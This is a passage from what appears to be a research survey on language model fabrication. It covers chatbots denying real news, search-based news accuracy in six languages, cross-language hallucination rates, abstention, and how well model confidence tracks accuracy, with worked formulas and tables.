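A model can also make the opposite mistake and deny that a real event happened. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." According to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. It had no information about January 2026, so its denial was as much a fabrication as an invented account of the capture would have been.

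From a model's training data alone, an event after its cutoff can't be distinguished from one that never happened. ChatGPT's data included neither Maduro's capture nor the "Delta Air train crash" that Jung and Gonen invented for their test of nonexistent concepts. In both cases, the model could accurately answer that it has no record of the event, but that the event could have happened since the data ended.

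Tests don't always reward that answer over a flat denial. Jung and Gonen's test accepts either one, so training a model to do well on it could make the model more likely to deny real news. Pęzik and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their grading. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, and a model that says he is still alive when asked about his death might get full marks for a sensible reply.

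Developers can use the system prompt, the text they place before every conversation, to instruct a model to be more careful. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish. Anthropic's tells Claude that it often can't know whether something happened after its cutoff, and that it should tell the user so. xAI's tells Grok: "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." This could make Grok less likely to admit ignorance when it hasn't searched, but the researchers caution that they can't separate the effect of the prompts from other differences between the products.

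ChatGPT could also have looked the event up. A chatbot with web search first decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the model writes a query, a search engine returns some pages, and software adds text from them to the conversation before the model answers. Searching takes time and computing power, so most chatbots don't do it for every question.

The decision not to search seems to have caused the Maduro error. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search and calls the failure a product defect. *Wired* had described the error as expected behaviour for a model with an old cutoff. The comparison is imperfect because much more had appeared online by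 5 January and OpenAI could have changed the search settings in between, but a cutoff can't explain why the same product answered correctly two days later.

Perplexity, a chatbot built around search (and unrelated to the measure of the same name), also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it probably came from misinformation. A company spokesman told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. A question about surprising news may get less checking because it looks suspicious, even though surprising news is what a user would want to check.

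### Same-day news with search

Suzgun and colleagues tested how well chatbots answer questions about the news when search is switched on. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took that day's articles from six BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation. Six chatbots answered all of them, usually within a day of the article's publication.

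Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, but that doesn't explain the other high scores. In 2022, the best systems with search got only about 60% on a weekly test based on English news quizzes. The tests aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

The researchers then switched search off for the English questions. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 46 for Grok 4. Of each day's 25 questions, Grok 4 got fewer than one wrong with search and about 12 wrong without it. This is strong evidence that most of the accuracy on recent events comes from search rather than better memory.

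Without search, the models still got 51–61% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Some questions about the day's news can be answered from older information. For example, a question based on an article about a murder plot was which part of the Indian government houses its foreign intelligence agency. In other cases, a model could use earlier information about a continuing story to rule out some of the options. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would answer questions about a completely unexpected event.

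The main test was multiple choice with no option to decline, so it measures accuracy, not fabrication. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without answer choices. Accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70%, with the smallest loss for Gemini 3 Pro (11 points) and the largest for GPT-4o mini (22 points). This shows that multiple choice inflates the chatbots' scores. But the graders marked "I could not find" as wrong, just as they would an invented answer, so the results don't show how often the chatbots made something up.

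### Finding the wrong page

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three AI models sorted these by cause and attributed more than 70% to retrieval. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details. Misreading the correct page caused only 3%. The exact shares are uncertain because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, but retrieval was by far the most common cause.

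A chatbot's model usually writes the search query and decides which results to trust, so a better model could prevent some of these failures even with the same search engine.

One question was how many children were among the nine dead after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC article gave the number as six, but GPT-5 answered five and cited *People* magazine. Such an answer is wrong but has a source, unlike one that a model invents without evidence. Some answers marked wrong were defensible. When asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from figures on Wikipedia and chose five million, whereas the BBC had written "about six million".

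Even with search, a model can fabricate details to fill gaps in what it finds. Another question was when a Tumbler Ridge councillor learned that his wife had survived the shooting. The BBC's answer was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro found when the lockdown began and that it had lasted more than two hours, worked out that people must have left at about 15:30, and gave that as the time he heard the news. None of the evidence it described included the time he heard. The judges classified 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors as cases where it overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, compared with 6–10% for the other chatbots.

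A chatbot with search can lack evidence just as a model without it can, but the shortage is in the pages it can find rather than in its training data. Chatbots most often failed to find anything useful when a question concerned a local incident or a person few outlets had covered. This resembles the long-tail pattern in closed-book tests, although Suzgun and colleagues did not count how many pages covered each event, so they couldn't measure how coverage related to these failures.

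Some existing pages are also off limits to AI companies. The BBC tells their crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action over unauthorized copying. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Companies that respect the BBC's wishes are at a disadvantage in a test built from its articles. Claude still got 90% right, so other websites must have carried most of the facts.

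### Questions with a false detail

Search helps much less when the question contains a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of the English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". In one case, the BBC had reported a group's estimate that the White House had carried out 53% of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation instead. A chatbot that found the figure but overlooked the false attribution would choose 53% and be marked wrong.

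The table gives the results for the four chatbots that took this test, along with the main results for all six.

| Chatbot | Correct, all languages | Correct, Hindi | Correct, false detail in question | Pointed out the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
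| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

On ordinary English questions from the same days, the four chatbots scored 88–96%. On questions containing a false detail, Claude pointed out the detail 78% of the time but chose the correct option only 46% of the time. In a conversation, a user would at least see the warning even when the answer was wrong.

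The researchers conclude that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64% of the time, but that figure is the share of questions in which it did not point out the false detail. A chatbot can fail to point out a false detail without accepting it. Grok 4 did not point it out in 41% of cases but chose a wrong answer in only 30%. GPT-5's 19% accuracy is better evidence of a problem. The researchers asked each chatbot only 100 questions, and they designed the alterations to be hard to spot, so ordinary users' mistakes might mislead chatbots less often.

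### Searching in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for each of the other five languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English, so Hindi's lower score doesn't reflect a general drop in accuracy outside English.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often answered from English pages. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave the figure as 7%. A chatbot found the more widely quoted range of 10–12% on an English industry website and answered 10%. Both figures had a source, but the user had asked about the one in the Hindi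 report.

Search also helped less in Hindi than in any other language. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 percentage points, compared with 31 in English. The models' accuracy without search was already near 60% in Hindi, so the shortfall appeared mainly when they had to find the day's news.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories. The BBC's Hindi service published more about local events, transport and education, and chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. But they also did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared only education stories. All the searches came from computers in the United States, which may have led search engines to favour English pages. Searches from India might give better results, but the researchers have not yet tested that.

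## Fabrication across languages

Studies disagree about whether models fabricate more in languages with little text online, largely because they measured different things. A model answering from memory has less to draw on in these languages, so if fabrication rises as evidence thins, it should be more common in Icelandic than in German. Early evidence suggested this. Chataigner and Taïk (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, scored free-text answers with a multilingual version of FActScore, which checks a text claim by claim, and found that fabrication rates differed especially between high- and low-resource languages. A later study of 30 languages found no such relationship, and another found the lowest rates in Swahili and Yoruba.

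### Thirty languages, counted by the token

For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions about 25,685 Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. Eleven open models with at most 9 billion parameters each wrote free-form answers without seeing the articles.

That is far too many answers to check by hand, so the researchers trained a detector. It takes an answer together with the relevant article and marks each token as hallucinated or not. Its training data consisted of about 30,000 English examples with inserted errors, which the researchers translated by machine into the other languages. Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its counts with this formula:

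rate = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100%

H is the number of tokens the detector marked, and N is the number of tokens in all the answers. P is the detector's precision, the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated. R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it marked.

Suppose the answers contain 10,000 tokens and the detector, which has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, marks 1,200 of them as hallucinated. About 720 of the marked tokens are then actually hallucinated. Since the detector finds only 80% of hallucinated tokens, the total is about 900, and the hallucination rate is about 9%.

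The models' average hallucination rates were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate (5.83%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.81%). The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and so produced more hallucinated tokens, but the rate per token had almost no correlation with answer length (r = −0.05).

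The rates for individual languages are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Human annotators labelled errors in only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, including Sindhi and Hebrew, the researchers estimated precision and recall using answers with errors inserted by GPT-4. For the five languages with both kinds of data, the two sets of rates agreed fairly well (r = 0.83), but all five have plenty of text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports no earlier comparison of detectors across high- and low-resource languages on factual questions, so there was little reason to assume the agreement would extend to Sindhi.

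The correction also assumes that precision is the same on the test data as on real answers, but precision falls when errors are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false tokens and wrongly marks 5% of true ones. If 30% of the tokens in the test data are false, its precision there is 87%. On real answers where only 5% of tokens are false, the formula would give a rate of 9.5%. In a language where the detector wrongly marks 2% of true tokens, it would give 7.0% for the same real rate. Errors of this size wouldn't account for the gap between Hebrew and Sindhi, but they could hide a modest relationship between fabrication and the amount of text in a language.

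The choice of questions is probably a bigger problem. Each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only articles with at least 2,000 characters and a reasonable history of edits. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass may be mostly about subjects that are also well covered in English, while a large one can also have long articles about minor local politicians. If so, the questions in high-resource languages were about more obscure subjects, which would offset any advantage from having more text.

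Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models that officially support more languages had higher hallucination rates (r = 0.88, p = 0.049). A correlation that strong with a p-value so close to 0.05 implies only about five data points. The Gemma models, officially English-only, had the lowest rates, while EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages, had one of the higher rates. The models also differ in their developers and training data, so the correlation is weak evidence that adding languages causes fabrication.

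### Reading an article in Icelandic

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about low-resource languages. They tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, again with a trained detector. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
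| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

These figures measure how much content departed from a supplied text, not how much the models invented from memory. Thoresen and Smart deliberately did not assess whether that content was true. Their questions came from a reading-comprehension dataset, and each came with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer word for word. A model could do badly on this test because it reads Icelandic poorly, even if it knows a great deal about the subject. The results are therefore compatible with those of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, whose models had no article to read.

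Part of the Icelandic figure may also come from false alarms by the detector, which Thoresen and Smart warn may be more common in lower-resource languages. They don't report its accuracy in Icelandic. On test data with inserted errors, it did about equally well in Danish and German, so the gap between those two is probably real.

Another possible cause is the way software divides text into tokens. Words in low-resource languages tend to split into more tokens, which Thoresen and Smart think could inflate the share of tokens that are fabricated. That share would rise if the false words, which are often names, split more than the rest, but it wouldn't change if every word split into twice as many tokens.

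The gap between languages also depends on whether one counts tokens or answers. For the smallest model, the rate per token was about twice as high in Icelandic as in Danish (36% against 17%), but the share of answers with an error was only slightly higher (60% against 52%).

Abstention widens the gap between the two measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions in English, using 200 tokens for each answer, 20 of which are false. Asked the same questions in Sindhi, it answers five, using 80 tokens for each answer, eight of which are false. For each of the other five, it uses ten tokens to say that it doesn't know. Its rates per token are nearly the same, at 10% in English and 8.9% in Sindhi, but it fabricated something for every question in English and for only half of them in Sindhi. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues didn't count abstentions, so their results can't show whether anything like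 this happened.

### Swahili, Yoruba and "I don't know"

Abstention seems to have kept fabrication down in one test of 18 languages. In their survey of memorization in machine learning, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates in the test, probably because limited resources led models to answer "I don't know" more often.

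The finding comes from *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023), in which Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues gave models questions, each with up to ten Wikipedia passages in the same language. They told the models to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". For some questions, native speakers had judged every passage irrelevant, and a "yes" to one of these counted as a "hallucination". The models didn't have to produce an answer, so the hallucination rate doesn't measure how often they made one up.

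Thakur and colleagues also gave a different explanation. Swahili and Yoruba have small Wikipedias, so a search for relevant passages is likely to return some that are clearly off topic and easy to reject. This would explain the low rates even if the models were not especially cautious.

The other half of their test, in which at least one passage contained the answer, helps to decide between the two explanations. If the irrelevant passages were simply easier to reject, models should still have recognised the relevant ones. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, the model with published figures for every language.

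| Language | Answer absent, model replied "yes" | Answer present, model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% |
| Yoruba | 23.6% | 50.0% |
| Average of 18 languages | 40.0% | 25.5% |

Mistral missed more than half of the Swahili answers that were in the passages it was given. The survey's explanation fits this model better than the original one, because Mistral said "yes" less often in Swahili and Yoruba whether or not the passage contained the answer. Easier passages may also have contributed. Some of the missed answers may have been cut off, because the researchers kept only the first 375 tokens of each passage, which is less text in a language whose words split into many tokens.

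This reluctance was easy to change without teaching the model more Swahili. When Thakur and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the prompt, Mistral's false "yes" replies in Swahili rose from 15% to 35%, and its missed answers fell from 58% to 23%.

The pattern also did not hold for low-resource languages in general. Telugu, too, has far less text online than English, but Mistral's rate of false "yes" replies was higher in Telugu than in any other language. GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 25% in Swahili to 95% in Bengali. The Swahili and Yoruba results show that a model can become either more or less cautious in an unfamiliar language.

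### Local facts and widely shared ones

A question in Serbian can be about the Nile or about a small monastery in Montenegro. Plenty of text in other languages covers the Nile, so a model may be able to answer even if it has seen little Serbian. The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor measure of how often a model has seen the facts people ask about in that language.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, worked with Hungarian, Czech, Serbian, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese. For each language, they chose one group of Wikipedia articles that also exist in many other languages and another group that exist in no other language. GPT-4o wrote short questions about each group, and native speakers checked them, leaving 2,147. Twelve models answered from memory,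 and GPT-4o graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

All 12 models gave more wrong answers about local facts than about widely shared ones. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Model and kind of fact | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, widely shared | 89.9% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o, local | 34.2% | 19.1% | 46.7% | 57.8% |
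| DeepSeek-R1, widely shared | 91.1% | 0.4% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, local | 30.5% | 2.0% | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| o1-mini, widely shared | 79.8% | 3.9% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| o1-mini, local | 15.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 72.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, widely shared | 72.5% | 10.6% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, local | 13.4% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 69.2% |

These results are some of the clearest support for the fabrication claim. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points but its abstentions rose by only 18, so its wrong answers rose by 37. DeepSeek-R1 hardly abstained, so nearly all of its lost accuracy turned into wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview were wrong equally often on the local questions they attempted, but QwQ attempted fewer than half of the questions and so gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

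The prompt probably increased the number of wrong answers. The version Jiang and colleagues published asked for the model's "best guess" and a confidence score, which doesn't encourage a model to decline. The "not attempted" figures are also imperfect because they include partial answers and perhaps some that reasoning models never finished. QwQ-Plus left 42% of the widely shared questions unattempted, compared with 0.6% for the closely related QwQ-32B, and a gap that large looks more like the result of a technical fault than of caution.

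The results also suggest why Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no relationship with the size of a language. GPT-4o got 85–95% of the widely shared questions right in all nine languages. On local questions, it did better in Serbian (39%) than in Russian or Chinese (21% each), although Serbian has much less text online. Articles found only in the Russian or Chinese Wikipedia may well cover more obscure subjects than those found only in the Serbian one. The comparison is rough, since each of these languages had between 57 and 96 local questions, but it is consistent with this explanation.

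Training data also differs between developers, so a language's share of the web is at best a guide to its share of any particular model's training data. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered 52% of the local Chinese questions correctly, far more than GPT-4o, but only 14% of the local Russian ones.

How difficult a language appears can depend on the questions used to test it. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test covering 31 languages, found that scores can shift by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the questions are local or translated.

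### The same questions in different languages

The best test would be to ask current large models the same factual questions in many languages, without search, and count correct answers, abstentions and fabrications separately. Each experiment so far has done part of this.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025) tests whether models can answer questions in one language about facts recorded mainly in another. It takes questions about subjects that have an article in only one of 12 Wikipedias and translates each question into the other 11 languages. The eight models tested struggled with the translations, even when they could answer well in the original language. A model can evidently learn a fact and still fail to produce it because the question is in another language.

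When Jiang and colleagues translated their questions into English, most models did better on widely shared facts but generally worse on local ones. English has by far the most text overall, but probably very little of it is about a village mentioned only in the Vietnamese Wikipedia.

Models usually answer the same questions less accurately in other languages than in English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), all 25 models lost accuracy in all 13 other languages, by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and their confidence generally fell less than their accuracy. The largest losses were in Tamil (7.8 points) and Swahili (7.3), compared with 1.6–2.6 points in languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese. Larger models seem to be less affected. In *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of hallucination in Indian languages, Mistral-Nemo 12B scored 0.58 in English and between 0.26 and 0.33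 in the Indian languages, while two larger models were more consistent.

Lower accuracy leads to more fabrication unless models decline to answer often enough to compensate, and recent large models seldom decline outright. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models refused open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any language.

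Even GPT-4o's refusals could offset only a small part of an accuracy loss as large as the seven points in Swahili, although the two figures come from different models and tasks. The refusal count also leaves out answers that express doubt but still offer something useful, and some refusals may reflect companies' safety policies on medical advice.

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, covered many more languages. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other large models the same tasks in 203 languages, and told them they could refuse if they couldn't do a task reliably. In most cases the models still attempted more than 94% of the requests, often more than 98%, but got far fewer right. Only the open models regularly refused to write a short story or hold a practice conversation with a language learner.

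Those tasks were writing, translation and coding, where a typical failure was text in the wrong language or a program that didn't work, so they reveal little about invented facts. The prompts were also machine-translated, and some failures in the smallest languages may have come from garbled requests. But the experiment is good evidence that permitting a model to decline isn't enough to make it decline in a language it handles badly.

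One reason may be that models are poor at identifying which languages they can use. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model, in 20 different wordings, to list the languages it supports. Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from one language to 183, and English was the only language it both listed every time and could write reliably. Models' confidence in individual answers may also be less reliable in some languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) found that open models' confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right in 16 African languages than in English.

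Training a model further in one language can make it decline to answer more often in that language, including when the question has an answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) describes a test in which models received maths problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. When warned that a problem might be unsolvable, a model adapted to French declined most often in French, and one adapted to Greek declined most often in Greek. Both caught more of the impossible problems in the language they were adapted to, but they also rejected more of the solvable ones. Models built to be multilingual from the start caught impossible problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

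## Whether confidence falls along with evidence

An invented answer does less harm when the model also signals doubt, because the user can check it or software can hold it back. Badhe and colleagues claim in their survey that this signal is too weak on rare subjects, because confidence falls less than accuracy. They attribute this to the law of knowledge overshadowing, but that law predicts errors and has no term for confidence. Direct measurements mostly support the claim, though the size of the effect varies widely.

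### Four kinds of confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. Another is how often the model repeats an answer. If it answers the same question ten times and gives "Florence" seven times, its confidence in Florence is 70%. Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, or judge the wording of its reply, such as "I'm certain" or "possibly", which is normally all a user sees.

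In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recruited native speakers of seven languages to measure how much confidence wording conveys. For each of 560 replies, up to ten people marked the lowest and highest chance of being right that the phrasing implied. Japanese speakers gave lower values to confident phrases than speakers of other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to very doubtful ones. A hedge can therefore convey a different level of confidence after translation.

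Token probabilities are hard to interpret in free text, partly because many strings can express the same answer, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses. A model may split its probability among "Florence", "Florence, Italy" and "the city of Florence", so each looks less likely than the answer they share. Averaging over tokens can instead make a claim look more likely than it is. If a sentence has eight predictable tokens at 99% and one doubtful name at 30%, the average is 91%, although the whole claim depends on the name.

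### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

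In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions about common facts with 90% confidence and gets 88 right, then answers 100 about rare facts with 80% confidence and gets 25 right. Its confidence is 10 points lower on the rare facts, but its accuracy is 63 points lower, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 55. Each group makes up half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 28.5 points, usually written in papers as 0.285.

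Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented model scores 0.82, because most of its right answers are at 90% confidence and most of its wrong ones are at 80%. A developer who knew the model's record could treat "80%" as a 25% chance of being right, and use it as a warning that the answer is probably wrong.

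If the model had instead stated 80% for every answer, its AUROC would be 0.5 and no such correction could help. Confidence that tracks evidence too weakly is therefore much easier to fix than confidence that doesn't track it at all.

### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, asked three models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of each subject and each answer by the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

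The films were the best-known subjects on average and the basketball players the least known. Each cell below gives accuracy, then confidence.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95%, 99% | 73%, 95% | 35%, 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73%, 91% | 39%, 80% | 13%, 60% |
| Qwen2 7B | 43%, 82% | 26%, 78% | 10%, 75% |

All three models were less confident about basketball players than about films, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Llama 3's confidence fell 31 points while its accuracy fell 59. The drops were 20 and 60 points for GPT-3.5, and 8 and 33 for Qwen2. A later version of the study added three Qwen2.5 models, including a 7B model whose accuracy fell from 21% to 4% while its confidence rose from 75% to 79%.

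These comparisons mix popularity with the type of question. Birthplaces are mostly cities, and a model with no information about a player can still give a high probability to a big city. But the gap between confidence and accuracy also narrowed within each set of questions. GPT-3.5 was overconfident at every level of popularity, and its accuracy rose faster than its confidence as the subjects became better known.

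Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar subject can make a model confident even when it doesn't know the answer. A subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and question type. This is fairly weak evidence, because a single answer is either right or wrong, which limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with anything.

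Familiar answers may also keep a model's confidence up when its accuracy falls. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% whether models chose an obscure name or a famous one, but their accuracy was 45% for obscure choices and 3% for famous ones. Since 3% is far worse than guessing, the famous names must nearly always have been wrong options. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the test's design, but the models' confidence still did not fall to match it.

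### Stated percentages on common and rare facts

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran a more direct comparison using somewhat newer models. They sorted the PopQA questions by Wikipedia page views for the answer, then compared the top third with the bottom third. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini stated their confidence in each answer. A model that replied "I don't know" also had to give a best guess and its confidence in that guess.

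| Model and facts | Right, including guesses | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, common | 60% | 0.073 |
| GPT-5 mini, rare | 30% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini, common | 54% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o mini, rare | 21% | 0.479 |

Both models were much worse calibrated on rare facts. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but if all the calibration error here was overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini's confidence fell 17 points, from about 67% to 50%, while its accuracy fell 30 points. GPT-4o mini's confidence fell 11 points, from about 80% to 69%, while its accuracy fell 33 points.

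The difference between the models is larger on the questions they chose to answer. Both were right on about 35% of the rare questions they attempted. By the same calculation, their average confidence in those answers was about 57% for GPT-5 mini and 92% for GPT-4o mini. An application that showed only answers above 80% confidence would still show most of GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

### Which measure is most reliable

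Terranova and colleagues compared all four measures on the same multiple-choice questions, using 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, then wording, then stated percentages. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five. Some models also expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

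Asking for a verbal hedge also seems to make the token probabilities less well calibrated. The average ECE of the probability given to the chosen letter was 0.11 when the models only had to answer, and 0.28 when the prompt also contained examples of hedged answers and asked for one.

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options. In a smaller test of five chat models, wording was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. Neither measure was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.564 for wording and 0.554 for token probabilities. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true for all bases?", may have stopped making sense without the options. There is also a more general reason to expect a difference. The probability of the letter "B" in a multiple-choice test is the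 probability of choosing that answer, but the average for a free answer also includes the probabilities of ordinary words that have little to do with whether the fact is right.

A multiple-choice question also lists the correct answer for the model to recognise, so it is a poor test of whether the model can recall an obscure fact. Chat users rarely supply four options, so the good calibration of token probabilities in these tests is weak evidence about the reliability of ordinary replies.

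### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is the part of the second training stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Terranova and colleagues found that it made wording and stated percentages better calibrated, apparently because the tuned models were better at following the request to report confidence. It made token probabilities and agreement worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

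Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a large loss of calibration in free answers. They compared five base models, which have had only pretraining, with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, a trivia test. Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.018 before tuning and 0.262 afterwards. (The low figure for the base model is relevant to a theorem about fabrication that assumes calibration.)

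Confident errors also became much more common after tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer at least 95% probability on 38 questions, and the tuned version did so on 596. For Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. These errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. Most of the base models' errors had lower probabilities, so rejecting answers below 95% would have removed them.

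Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but judging by their own counts, the format of the conversation may matter at least as much. Base models received a few worked examples and then a question to complete, while tuned models received the question in a chat format. Giving the tuned models the base models' prompt removed many of the confident errors.

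| Model | Base version | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, base model's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the prompt held constant, only about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen3 and 15% for Llama 3. Tuning still multiplied Llama 3's confident errors by six, so the parameters matter too. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points after tuning in the main comparison, which would raise the expected calibration error (ECE) even if confidence had stayed the same.

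The two studies differ on whether tuning makes agreement among a model's repeated answers more or less informative. Huang and colleagues measured semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. It measures uncertainty across all possible answers, rather than confidence in a particular one. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, so agreement no longer helped identify the right answers. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning made agreement more informative.

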